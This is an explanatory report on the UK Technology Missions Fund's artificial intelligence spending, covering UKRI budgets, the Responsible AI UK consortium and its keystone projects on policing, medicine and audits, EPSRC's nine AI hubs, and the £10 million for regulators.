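# The UK's Technology Missions Fund and its spending on artificial intelligence

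## How the fund was set up and what it was for

The Technology Missions Fund is a British public fund for research and business innovation in artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technologies, engineering biology and telecommunications. The government announced it on 6 March 2023 with a budget of £250 million, which later rose to £320 million. AI received the largest share, £110 million, for the financial years 2022-23 to 2024-25. This money paid for Responsible AI UK, a research consortium led by the University of Southampton, and for grants to companies and universities applying AI in business and health and to cut emissions.

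The government announced a lot of other AI funding in the same months, and much of it went through the same organisations, so it is easy to credit the fund with programmes that other budgets paid for. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how research funding is distributed in the UK.

### UKRI and its budgets

The fund belongs to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research grants. UKRI consists of seven research councils, each responsible for a group of disciplines, together with Research England, which funds English universities, and Innovate UK, which gives grants to businesses. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is responsible for most academic AI research. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation providing support through grants* (2025) put UKRI's total budget for 2023-24 at £9.6 billion.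 Of this, £6.0 billion went on research and innovation grants, not counting block grants to English universities.

Ministers decide how much money UKRI gets. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy was responsible for this until February 2023, when the government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and gave it both UKRI and AI policy. The old department had £39.8 billion for research over the three years from 2022-23, as the science minister George Freeman told Parliament in a written answer (Freeman (2023), in *Research*), and most of it was to move to DSIT.

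UKRI received £25.1 billion of that settlement, and in 2022 it published how it would divide the money in *2022-23 – 2024-25 budget allocations*. The largest share, £16.4 billion, went to core budgets, the regular allocations that councils spend on their own programmes. Over the three years, EPSRC's core budget was £1.9 billion and Innovate UK's was £2.4 billion. For cross-UKRI programmes, which are outside the core budgets, UKRI sets aside a sum for a stated purpose and several councils spend it together.

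The Technology Missions Fund is a cross-UKRI programme, so a grant from EPSRC or Innovate UK may or may not come from the fund. UKRI separated the fund from other grants when it reported its AI spending. The *UK Research and Innovation corporate plan 2023 to 2024 update* lists £160 million, through EPSRC, for research clusters and business partnerships in AI and quantum technologies, and then "a further £250 million" through the technology missions.

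### The announcements of March 2023

The idea for the fund predated its announcement. In 2021 the government published an innovation strategy built around "innovation missions". The government planned to match these with a list of strategic technologies that included AI, engineering biology and quantum, according to ITPro's *Government sets out investment strategy to spark UK innovation*. In its corporate plan for 2022 to 2025, UKRI then promised to develop "a programme to derive strategic advantage from high potential technologies". By November 2022 the investment committee of UKRI's board had reviewed a business case for an "Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation Programme", according to *Minutes of the UKRI Board Meeting* (Berriman, 2023). This was probably the AI part of the future fund, though the minutes give only the programme's title.

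The government publicly launched the fund on 6 March 2023 as part of a larger plan, *The UK Science and Technology Framework*, a strategy running to 2030 and the new department's first major piece of work. Officials had assessed more than 50 technologies against eight criteria, including market potential, national security and health, and picked five as critical: AI, engineering biology, future telecommunications, semiconductors and quantum technologies. The same day, *Science and Technology Update*, a written statement to Parliament by the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, listed the government's "immediate investments", starting with £250 million for technology missions in AI, quantum and engineering biology.

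UKRI confirmed the sum and its division within days, and the Henry Royce Institute's *UKRI announces £250m to secure the UK’s world-leading position* (2023) reproduced the announcement on 10 March. The Spring Budget followed on 15 March, nine days after the fund was announced. The Budget's main item for AI was a separate commitment of £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and a computing resource for AI researchers, as Freeman (2023) later explained in the written answer *Science*.

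The UK government has since withdrawn the 2023 Framework and replaced it with a version that keeps the same five technologies but calls telecommunications "advanced connectivity technologies".

### How the money was divided

The original £250 million consisted of £110 million for AI, £70 million for quantum technologies and £70 million for engineering biology. A further £70 million for future telecommunications brought the total to £320 million. Semiconductors, the fifth critical technology, were never part of the fund, and UKRI planned to support them through EPSRC and Innovate UK instead.

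UKRI gives these figures on its page about the fund, last updated in July 2026, and they match those of March 2023. Its corporate plan for 2023-24 differs, listing "key investments" of £100 million for AI, £70 million for quantum and £73 million for engineering biology. These add up to £243 million, £7 million less than the total in the same plan, and UKRI did not explain the difference. For AI, £110 million is the better figure to use because the announcement and the later accounts both give it.

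UKRI split the AI money among four themes:

- **Emissions.** Developing and deploying advanced AI techniques in sectors that emit a lot of greenhouse gas, such as transport, energy and agriculture.
- **Health.** Bringing AI that clinicians and patients can trust into work with complex health data, so that healthcare makes more use of it.
- **Business productivity.** Spreading AI to sectors that had so far made little use of it, with agriculture, construction, transport and the creative industries as the examples.
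- **Responsible and trustworthy AI.** An "overarching" investment, meant to make the technology developed under the other themes reflect human and societal values.

UKRI attached numerical targets to some of these themes. Its reasoning for the responsible AI theme was partly economic, because it expected greater public trust to lead to greater adoption. Research on responsible AI was therefore both an end in itself and a condition for the success of the rest of the programme.

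The productivity theme overlaps with BridgeAI, an Innovate UK programme that helps businesses in those same sectors adopt AI. In March 2023 UKRI called BridgeAI a "parallel" programme. On its current page it describes £35 million from the BridgeAI core budget as support for the fund's £110 million. The BridgeAI name therefore covers money from two budgets, and counting the combined £145 million as the fund's AI spending overstates it by £35 million.

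### The spending period and who was in charge

The fund officially ran for three financial years, but the first was almost over when the government announced it, since the British financial year ends on 31 March. UKRI said in its March announcement that it would open competitions throughout 2023 and into the following year. This left about two years to run competitions, choose winners and spend the money, a tight schedule for academic research given that UKRI awards most of its research grants for two to four years. In a 2025 brochure about the fund, UKRI dated the investment "2023 to 2025 and beyond", which fits with projects continuing after the original budget period ended.

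A Programme and Governance Board oversees the fund's strategy and decisions. Its chair, EPSRC executive director Kedar Pandya, is also the fund's senior responsible owner, the civil service's term for the one person answerable for a programme. The fund's partners include all nine parts of UKRI, DSIT, the National Quantum Computing Centre and the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. According to EPSRC's *Council Minutes December 2025* (2025), UKRI's later four-year settlement includes priority programmes that also have a single responsible owner each, drawn from UKRI's executive chairs.

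### What made it a "missions" fund

In most research council grant schemes, researchers propose what they want to study. In a mission, the funder picks a goal first and then pays for whatever mix of research, development and business adoption might reach it. UKRI intended its technology missions both to apply the technologies to large problems such as net zero, healthy ageing and energy security, and to build long-term British capability in the technologies themselves. At the launch, Freeman put the second aim in commercial terms, saying that for 40 years Britain had led the science and then lost the industrial investment to competitors.

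The word "mission" fits some parts of the fund better than others. It suits the work on cutting emissions from transport and farming, which has a specific problem to solve and uses AI as one means of doing so. Responsible AI is more of a field of research, with no obvious end point.

The nearest predecessor was the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, later renamed the UKRI Challenge Fund, which supported 20 "challenges" in four areas: clean growth, the ageing society, the future of mobility, and AI and the data economy. It too brought universities and companies together and sought private money alongside the public grants. But most of its areas were problems or parts of the economy, whereas the Technology Missions Fund started from a list of technologies and then looked for problems they might apply to. UKRI budgeted £542 million for the older fund in 2021-22 alone, more than for the whole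 Technology Missions Fund over three years. By the time of the Framework, the older fund was winding down, with its budget falling from £457 million in 2022-23 to £96 million in 2024-25.

UKRI's leadership had mixed feelings about the older model. The Challenge Fund's money came from the National Productivity Investment Fund, a Treasury pot with strict conditions. In September 2022 Ottoline Leyser, then UKRI's chief executive, used it as an example of how not to manage money, citing "rigid ring fences for budgets and complex governance arrangements", according to *Minutes of the URKI Board Meeting* (Berriman, 2023). Leyser added that the last Spending Review had brought fewer and more flexible ring fences. The Technology Missions Fund may not have gone very far in that direction, since it had a fixed sum for each technology, an end date and its own board.

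### Was it new money?

The government presented the fund as new money. Its press release of 6 March, *Plan to forge a better Britain through science and technology unveiled* (2023), announced "over £370 million in new government funding" within a package of around £500 million. According to a note to editors, everything was new except £117 million for AI doctorates.

Besides £250 million for the Technology Missions Fund, the package contained up to £50 million to attract private and philanthropic co-investment, £50 million for laboratories, £10 million for a seed fund, £9 million for a quantum computing centre and £8 million to recruit AI researchers from abroad. These add up to £377 million, and the doctorates bring the total to £494 million. The Technology Missions Fund made up about two thirds of the money the government called new.

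The next day, Donelan (2023), in *Science and Technology Framework*, presented the plan to the Commons and repeated that £370 million was "new money". Chi Onwurah, speaking for the Labour opposition, asked how much of it was truly new and, if it was new, how Donelan was paying for it. Donelan replied that it was "a new spending commitment that we had not previously outlined". Donelan was using "new" to mean not previously announced, and did not say how the spending would be paid for.

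Asked in writing where the £250 million came from, Freeman (2023) replied in *Technology* on 10 March that it "derives from the R&D settlement confirmed at the Spending Review 2021". The fund was therefore a new decision about how to spend money, but it added nothing to the total that the Treasury had promised for research some 16 months earlier.

It is less certain which part of the settlement the money came from. It is reasonable to infer that it came from the £811 million in UKRI's 2022 allocations for new cross-UKRI strategic programmes, which UKRI had yet to design. That budget matched the fund's purpose and dates, rising from £100 million in 2022-23 to £247 million and then £464 million in the next two years. Even if it had to cover the £185 million UKRI had promised for five research themes and the £65 million for an interdisciplinary scheme, £561 million remained, enough for the whole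 £320 million. But UKRI did not name the Technology Missions Fund in the allocations, and Freeman's answer refers only to the settlement as a whole. The department also held research money outside UKRI's allocation, which could have been the source instead.

Whether the money was new was a sore question because two weeks earlier, in late February, the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), an advocacy group, had found in a Treasury spending document that the old business department had handed back £1.6 billion. The money had been meant for British membership of EU research programmes, chiefly Horizon Europe, which the UK had been unable to join since Brexit. CaSE's *The surrender of the £1.6bn* (2023) collected the promises ministers had made about it. In 2021 the department had said that the allocation would go to British research programmes if the UK could not join Horizon. Nusrat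 Ghani, then science minister, had told a Commons committee in October 2022 that this commitment "absolutely" still stood.

In the debate of 7 March, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Science and Technology Committee, asked for a commitment that the money would return to the science budget. Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party cited the Russell Group of universities, which had observed that £370 million fell far short of £1.6 billion. The £250 million for technology missions was less than a sixth of the £1.6 billion. Donelan answered that the £1.6 billion had been earmarked for Horizon, that the UK had not been able to join, and that this was "why the money is no longer available". The government's pledge to spend £20 billion a year on research by 2024-25 was unaffected, and funding remained available if the UK did join.

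Freeman gave much the same account in a written reply three days later, saying that departments usually return underspends to the Treasury towards the end of the year and that the delay in joining the EU programmes had produced a large one (Freeman (2023), in *Science*). This is a fair explanation of Treasury practice, but it does not answer CaSE's complaint that ministers had promised to make an exception for this money. The £20 billion pledge does not answer it either, because the pledge concerned the level of spending in 2024-25, while the £1.6 billion had dropped out of the budget for 2022-23.

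## Responsible AI UK

UKRI pursued the fund's theme of responsible and trustworthy AI mainly through one large consortium, Responsible AI UK (RAI UK). In June 2023, UKRI announced a £31 million award to the consortium in *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*. RAI UK was to pay for research, run skills programmes, advise businesses and give policymakers evidence for future regulation.

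Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at the University of Southampton, leads the consortium. The other members are Cambridge, Glasgow, King's College London, Nottingham, Queen's University Belfast, Swansea and University College London, according to the University of Southampton's *How are Responsible AI UK connecting the AI ecosystem* (2023). King's reported a £5 million share of the award in *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023).

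The consortium grew out of an earlier UKRI programme, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, which studied robots, vehicles and software that act with little human supervision. Ramchurn directed that programme's research hub, which Southampton ran with Nottingham and King's. RAI UK later paid for a partnership between the hub and Good Systems, a research programme at the University of Texas at Austin.

### From £31 million to £35 million

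In its original call for bids, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, UKRI offered one grant of up to £25 million at 80% of full economic cost, meaning that UKRI pays 80% of what a university project costs and the university pays the rest. Since £25 million is 80% of £31.25 million, the £31 million is probably the full cost of the programme, of which UKRI pays about £25 million. UKRI's announcements describe the whole sum as awarded.

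RAI UK now gives its funding as £35 million. The increase is a further £4 million that UKRI committed through the Technology Missions Fund in May 2024, according to *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. The call had allowed for such increases. If the £4 million is what UKRI pays, the £35 million combines it with a figure calculated on a different basis.

It is also unclear whether the fund pays for all of RAI UK. In 2024 UKRI described the programme as backed by both the fund and EPSRC. The call set the grant to run from 1 May 2023 to 31 March 2028, three years past the end of the fund's budget period, and fixed the spending profile for only the first two years. EPSRC may therefore be covering some of the later years. The grant lasts four years and eleven months, which is why UKRI calls RAI UK a four-year programme while King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* gives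 five years.

### How RAI UK hands out money

RAI UK does its own research and funds other people's. According to RAI UK's (2025) terms for its collaboration grants, EPSRC pays the University of Southampton, which passes money on to other institutions under EPSRC's standard conditions. In the original call, UKRI suggested splitting the money into three roughly equal parts for the leadership team and its research, further research led by the consortium, and competitions open to others.

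RAI UK sets the subjects of these competitions and UKRI advertises them. UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects* gives the rules for the largest one. RAI UK chose three themes after public meetings and roundtables around the country: the use of AI in organisations and economies, its harms and benefits, and its law and regulation. UK universities, research institutes and NHS bodies with research capacity could apply. Companies and foreign universities could take part only as partners.

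A first panel narrowed down the expressions of interest, experts reviewed the full applications, and a second panel picked the winners. RAI UK leaders and outsiders sat on both panels. To limit conflicts of interest, RAI UK's own investigators could not lead a project or charge their time to it, though they could be co-leads or advisers. The restriction did not cover their universities, and Glasgow, a member of the consortium, won one of the three grants.

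A project's spending could not differ from its yearly plan by more than 5%, and the project could not run past its end date, even at no extra cost. These terms constrain academic projects, which often start slowly because they have to recruit researchers first.

RAI UK had given out £13 million by May 2024. By January 2026 the total was over £17 million, about half of its stated funding, according to RAI UK (2026).

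### The keystone projects

In May 2024 UKRI announced £12 million for five projects. Most of it, £10.5 million, went to three "keystone" projects, which RAI UK intended as the pillars of its research. The call had offered up to £10 million for three to five grants of £2 million to £3.5 million each, so RAI UK chose to fund a few projects at close to the maximum size. The £10.5 million came out of the original award.

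#### PROBabLE Futures: AI in policing and the courts

Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, leads PROBabLE Futures. Northumbria University's *Major funding for flagship research project on AI in Law Enforcement* (2024) gives the grant as £3.4 million, which is 80% of the project's full economic cost. The university has since also called it a £4.2 million project, counting the full cost.

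The project studies "probabilistic" AI, meaning systems whose outputs are likely to be right but not certain. Examples are facial recognition, tools that predict crime, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Oswald is concerned about what happens when an uncertain output moves through the justice system. For instance, a facial recognition match might begin as a lead for a detective. If it reaches a prosecutor or a jury without its error rate, they may treat it as a fact.

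The researchers began by finding out which tools were in use, because no single public list existed. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (2025) presented interim results, noting a heavy reliance on private suppliers and growing interest in language models. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the researchers also interviewed police officers, officials, lawyers, oversight bodies, academics and suppliers. They published the full results in June 2026 in an 88-page report, *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (2026), with Temitope Lawal of Northumbria as lead author.

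The team identified 70 AI tools, according to Northumbria University. Of these, 27 were in live use and around 34 were in trials or pilots, which leaves about nine still in development. Commercial suppliers provided 52% of the tools. Most were for community policing, intelligence and investigation, so their outputs enter a case early and can affect its later stages.

The researchers found benefits in transcription, redaction, crime analysis and identifying vulnerable people where police forces had matched a tool to a clear problem and tested it properly. Their main criticism was that the "human in the loop", the principle that a person checks the AI's output and takes responsibility for it, is often followed in name only. They also warned that these checks can become weaker as a tool improves. An officer who has read hundreds of accurate transcripts has little reason to read the next one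 closely, and so may miss a serious mistake.

Linking tools together makes this worse. Suppose one system transcribes an interview, a second summarises the transcript and a third uses the summary to assess risk. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 86% of the time. The real figure could be higher or lower, since a later tool may correct an earlier error or compound it.

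The team made 26 recommendations, including independent national evaluation of tools other than facial recognition, public registers of the tools in use and more research on linked systems. The map is a solid contribution because it fills a clear gap in public knowledge. The conclusion about human checking is less exact because it draws on what people in the system reported. There is still no figure for how often reviewers miss errors or how many cases those missed errors have affected.

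The researchers are now looking more closely at particular uses. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop on evaluating language models for police work, held when forces were already adopting them. The team has also held a mock trial, described in Northumbria University's *PROBabLE Futures Holds Its First Mock Trial Exploring AI-Generated Evidence*. Mock trials could supply some of the missing evidence, because they let researchers watch how a court handles an uncertain output.

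#### AdSoLve: language models in medicine and law

Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, leads AdSoLve, which received around £3.5 million. The project studies where language models fall short in medical and legal work and how to detect these failures before people rely on the models. When the grant was announced, Liakata pointed out that UK judges could already use language models to summarise cases. Her team is building benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and criteria for judging whether a system is fit for a particular use.

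In its annual report, RAI UK (2025) said that three NHS trusts had piloted the project's toolkit, that demographic bias in diagnostic tools had fallen by 15%, and that clinicians' confidence in AI outputs had risen by 20%. These would be important results, but RAI UK did not explain how the team measured bias, how many cases it covered or what it compared them with. Higher confidence is good only if the tools are reliable, and the PROBabLE Futures team identified misplaced confidence as a danger in policing. Both percentages are best treated as provisional until a full study is available.

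#### PHAWM: audits by non-experts

Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow leads the third project, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), which has about £3.5 million in funding. Specialists usually carry out AI audits, which are structured checks for errors, bias and other harms. PHAWM examines whether people without technical training, including those a system makes decisions about, can do these audits if they have the right tools.

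The team is developing its method in health, media content, cultural heritage and collaborative writing. In three-hour workshops on health, 17 people, including patients, teachers and parents, discussed what information they would need and how to define a harm. Ninety-six people who work in cultural heritage helped to design realistic audits. Both groups preferred the word "event" to "harm" because they wanted to record good effects as well as bad ones.

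By October 2025 the team had released a first version of its software and published the code. The work so far shows that non-experts can help design an audit. It is not yet known whether their audits find problems that specialists miss, or whether companies act on the results.

### Productivity and public voices

The other two projects announced in May 2024 shared £1.4 million of UKRI's additional £4 million. UKRI said the £4 million would also support the keystone projects, but did not break down the remaining £2.6 million.

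The Productivity Institute received £650,000 for a project, led by the economist Diane Coyle, on which incentives, business models and regulations would encourage companies to adopt AI responsibly. This is close to UKRI's original economic argument for the theme, that trust leads to adoption. RAI UK has since reported an analysis of AI use across sectors of the UK economy, which is probably part of this work, but gave no findings.

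Public Voices in AI, led by Helen Kennedy of the University of Sheffield, received £750,000. Its partners included the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The researchers reviewed more than 300 studies of public attitudes to AI and worked with communities in Belfast, Southampton and Lambeth. They also gave up to £195,000 to four projects involving groups such as platform workers and asylum seekers. The main practical result is a guide and workbook for organisations that want to involve the public in developing AI.

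### Smaller grants

RAI UK's first grants, in 2023, were for "impact accelerators", which help researchers put existing work to use. Seven projects shared £1.8 million. One of them, led by Andrew McStay at Bangor University, worked on systems that detect or imitate human emotion. The project contributed to a technical standard on "emulated empathy" that the engineering body IEEE published in 2024. The grant was about a year old by then, so it probably paid for only the last stage of that work.

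UKRI offered up to £1 million for international partnerships in 2023-24, and the first round came to £300,000. In one partnership project, Stuart Reeves of the University of Nottingham and colleagues observed how passers-by deal with delivery robots in Britain and driverless shuttles in Sweden. Sweden's national road and transport research institute cited the findings in a policy document.

The collaboration grants of January 2026 are much smaller, totalling close to £200,000 for 11 projects, or about £18,000 each. They include an evaluation, in two NHS trusts, of software that writes up medical consultations, and a study of AI's effect on the gender pay gap. In November 2026, RAI UK's home page still described such projects' plans but not their findings.

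RAI UK has also given over £300,000 to researchers starting companies, as it announced in *Responsible Ai UK Awards over £300,000 to Enterprise Fellows*. These awards, the keystones and the two projects above total about £14.5 million. Later partnership rounds and six skills projects probably account for most of the rest of the £17 million.

### What "responsible AI" leaves out

UKRI left the meaning of "responsible and trustworthy" partly open, and made defining it one of the consortium's early tasks. Its call mentioned fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability and security. The later keystone call noted that the government had recently drawn attention to longer-term AI safety, but that "short to medium term risks remain outstanding".

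When the award was announced, Ramchurn said, "We don't need to fear artificial intelligence, it won't threaten humanity" (University of Southampton, *UK to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment*, 2023). About two weeks earlier, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers, had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

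The projects reflect Ramchurn's view. All three keystones study harms from AI in use: wrongful decisions in criminal justice, unreliable or biased answers in medicine and law, and damage that audits might catch. None studies alignment (getting advanced AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or control (keeping them in check if they don't). AdSoLve does test language models, but to see whether they are fit for particular jobs.

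Although the programme has a different purpose, a few smaller pieces of work come closer to alignment. In the DOMINOS project, Radu Calinescu's team at the University of York built tools for writing down the rules an autonomous system should follow and checking that they don't conflict. The project's examples included a diagnostic robot and a home assistance system. In November 2026 RAI UK also listed a paper on "preference optimization", a family of methods for training models on people's preferences, which many researchers would count as alignment.

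A separate body, the AI Safety Institute, was responsible for research on the most advanced models. The government set it up after the AI safety summit in November 2023, building on a taskforce that had received an initial £100 million that April, about three times RAI UK's award. Unlike RAI UK, the institute employs its own researchers to test models from the leading companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it described its tests as covering areas critical to national security and public safety.

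In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Bias is central to much of RAI UK's work, so the change sharpened the division between RAI UK and the institute.

Karanam argued for focusing on harms from the use of AI in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Her team at University College London analysed 3,718 answers from AI researchers who were asked what worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and 4.0% named alignment and control. The survey was part of Public Voices in AI, so RAI UK's programme helped produce the evidence for its own priorities.

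The figures support a weaker conclusion than Karanam drew. The question asked for a person's main worry, so someone who named misinformation may also take extinction seriously. The result also depends on how the answers were grouped. Existential risk, alignment, advanced AI and human disempowerment add up to 10.4%, almost as much as malicious use, although some answers may count under more than one heading. A survey of worries also can't establish how large a risk is. A better argument for RAI UK's focus is that police forces and hospitals already use these systems, often with weak checks, and that the AI Security Institute does not cover much of this.

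Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argued that AI companies' evaluations of their own models are not enough for proper oversight, and that states need credible outside testing. RAI UK's main projects do not provide such testing. The fund's main investment in responsible AI therefore did little about the dangers of the most capable models, and left them to an institute that depends on companies' cooperation.

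That cooperation proved fragile in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Two days later, RAI UK published a commentary with contributions from Ramchurn, whose title called the refusal "the end of the road for mutual collaboration". By then, RAI UK's leaders were taking a public position on testing frontier models, though their main projects dealt with other problems.

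### The programme in 2026 and after

RAI UK's website listed 345 publications in November 2026. In August 2025, RAI UK had reported 157 from a research database, but the two counts may use different rules. It had scheduled its second symposium for UK AI researchers for 24 November 2026, and further events for January and March 2027.

For 2026, RAI UK planned to help start companies, extend a network of more than 60 "AI champions" in the NHS, work with the police and defence sector, and develop better ways to measure AI performance. It set out no plans for after its grant ends. Under the original call, spending must end by 31 March 2028, the same day a keystone project would finish if it started on 1 May 2024 and ran for the maximum 47 months. In 2025, RAI UK estimated that its work had attracted at least £3 million in follow-on funding, less than a tenth of the £35 million it now has.

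## The research hubs, the regulators' £10 million and public computing

On 6 February 2024 the government announced over £100 million for AI research and regulation. It did so alongside DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the response to a consultation on its AI white paper of March 2023. The white paper proposed that existing regulators apply five principles, including fairness, transparency and accountability, in their own fields, initially without new legislation. The response kept this approach but also made a case for binding rules on the few companies that develop the most capable models.

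The government named the Technology Missions Fund as the source of only one new item in the package, £19 million for 21 projects on trustworthy AI in business. The UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* and UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* identify the budgets for most of the rest. The fund might appear to have paid for the whole package because UKRI distributes most of the money and because DSIT mentioned the fund's original £250 million in the response just after Responsible AI UK and the Alan Turing Institute.

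| Item | Amount | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nine AI research hubs | £80 million | EPSRC |
| 21 business projects on trustworthy AI | £19 million | Technology Missions Fund |
| AI skills and tools for regulators | £10 million | Not named |
| Research partnerships with the US | £9 million | International Science Partnerships Fund |
| Ten studies of responsible AI | £2 million | Arts and Humanities Research Council |

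These items add up to £120 million, of which the Technology Missions Fund paid just under a sixth. The fund could not have paid for all of them, because its entire AI budget was £110 million and Responsible AI UK already had a large part of that.

EPSRC runs the partnerships with the US, but a separate government fund for international research pays for them. Innovate UK's BridgeAI programme delivers the £19 million. UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI* confirms that this money comes from the Technology Missions Fund.

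UKRI's headline figure of £100 million is hard to reconstruct. The hubs, the US partnerships and the ten studies come to £91 million, and the £7.6 million that UKRI confirmed for responsible AI research in the arts and humanities raises the total to £98.6 million. Adding the £19 million, which UKRI also described as part of the £100 million, would raise it to £117.6 million.

The ten studies lasted six months each. Marion Oswald led one of them, a study of the committee that advises West Midlands Police on data ethics. Three months later, Oswald's PROBabLE Futures project won its grant from Responsible AI UK. Both grants concern AI in policing, but they drew on different budgets, and only the second grant's money came from the Technology Missions Fund.

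### Nine hubs from two competitions

EPSRC chose the hubs through two competitions. UKRI's *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence* offered up to £20 million for three hubs on the theory behind AI. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research* offered up to £60 million for six more, some to use AI to do science and engineering differently and others to develop methods for data that is incomplete, noisy or constantly changing.

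UKRI named EPSRC as the funder of both competitions and placed them under EPSRC's strategic delivery plan, which sets out the council's own programmes. The maximum sums for the two competitions also add up to exactly the £80 million announced. Unless grant records show a contribution from the Technology Missions Fund, the whole amount should count as EPSRC funding.

The two competitions defined their funding limits differently. A science or data hub could have a full economic cost of up to £12 million. EPSRC pays 80% of this, or £9.6 million, leaving the universities to cover £2.4 million. For the mathematics hubs, the limits of £6 million to £8 million covered only EPSRC's share, so the largest possible hub would have a full cost of £10 million. EPSRC's maximum contribution therefore differed by £1.6 million between the two kinds of hub, rather than the £4 million suggested by the stated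 limits.

By the same arithmetic, EPSRC's £80 million supports research with a full cost of about £100 million. The £80 million is more than three times the roughly £25 million that UKRI probably pays towards Responsible AI UK's original award.

The government announced the hubs together with its regulatory policy, and Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, said the investment was "only possible as a result of our pro-innovation approach to AI". But the hubs were a research council programme that was already well under way. Applications for the mathematics hubs had closed on 8 June 2023, eight months before DSIT published its response.

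Eight universities lead the nine hubs. Judging by their subjects, the first three below are the mathematics hubs.

| Lead university | Director | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol | Sidharth Jaggi | Theory of intelligent systems distributed across many parts |
| Lancaster | Paul Fearnhead | Probability and uncertainty in AI |
| Oxford | Michael Bronstein | Geometry, topology and probability as foundations for AI |
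| Bristol | Seth Bullock | Collective intelligence from live data, for example in pandemics and cities |
| Edinburgh | Sotirios Tsaftaris | Cause and effect in healthcare data |
| Edinburgh | Themis Prodromakis | Design of electronic materials and microchips |
| Liverpool and Imperial College London | Andrew Cooper and Kim Jelfs | Chemical discovery |
| Newcastle | Rajiv Ranjan | Security and reliability of AI that runs close to its data |
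| University College London | David Barber | Generative models |

Some of this work is closer to technical AI safety than Responsible AI UK's keystone projects are. EPSRC suggested topics for the mathematics hubs that included interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), robustness and verification. It refused proposals that only applied existing AI methods to a new area.

The Lancaster hub, for example, is looking for ways to add measures of uncertainty to AI methods. Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, but the score can be misleading. A well-calibrated system is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence. Fearnhead's work is a mathematical counterpart to Oswald's work on uncertain outputs in policing.

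Tsaftaris's hub in Edinburgh works on a different weakness. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, hospital records will show that people who take it die more often. A model trained on those records may predict deaths accurately while wrongly suggesting that the drug is harmful. To recommend a treatment, the model has to estimate what would happen to the same patient with and without the drug. Causal methods are meant to make that estimate, but they depend on assumptions that the data alone often can't confirm.

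Ranjan's team at Newcastle studies "edge" AI, which processes data near where a device collects it instead of sending it to a distant data centre. Eleven other universities are helping the team examine how cyberattacks and other disturbances affect these systems.

EPSRC required every hub to set targets for its main outputs within six months of starting. The mathematics hubs had to begin on 1 February 2024 and have funding for 60 months, so they should run until early 2029. Theoretical research like theirs can take years to affect the systems people use, and the number of papers a hub publishes in the meantime will be a poor guide to its value.

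### What happened to the regulators' £10 million

The £10 million was for regulators to build their knowledge of AI and develop tools for dealing with it, including technical ones for examining AI systems. DSIT acknowledged that some regulators already had the right expertise while others were less prepared. It asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024.

DSIT had announced the money but was still working out how to distribute it, according to a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The government expected to launch a fund that summer and allocate the money during 2024-25 and 2025-26.

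In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge" in its report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. It was particularly concerned about Ofcom, the communications regulator, which was also taking on broad new duties under the Online Safety Act. According to the law firm Wiggin, the committee calculated that an even split among 14 regulators would give each the equivalent of about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. The committee asked the next government to give the regulators more money and suggested considering a levy on the industry.

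The comparison with Microsoft gives the committee's conclusion little support, because a regulator doesn't need an income anywhere near that of the companies it regulates. The conclusion is better supported by how little the money would buy. An even split would give each regulator about £714,000, enough for a handful of specialists for two years. This could make a real difference to a small regulator that had no AI staff, but it would not pay for a lasting team or for many long investigations.

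Labour won the general election in July 2024, so the new government had to reply. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's record of the reply, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), is dated 10 January 2025. According to *Governance of AI*, by the lawyer Tom Whittaker, the government said it was committed to giving regulators the right expertise and resources and would fund their AI capabilities. Whittaker's summary doesn't mention a sum or a levy.

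In September 2025 the government announced £2.7 million for this purpose in *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. The money came through the AI Capability Fund, run by the Regulatory Innovation Office, a unit that Labour had set up within DSIT to help new technologies through regulation. By October the total had risen to £3.6 million, according to the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025).

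Two of the awards have published amounts. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four regulators including Ofcom work together, received £800,000 for an online library of digital regulation (DRCF, 2025). The Office for Nuclear Regulation received £261,028 for a project running from September 2025 to March 2026 (ONR, 2025). The regulator is using a "sandbox", a supervised setting for trying out new technology, to explore how nuclear sites could safely use AI for computer vision and sorting data.

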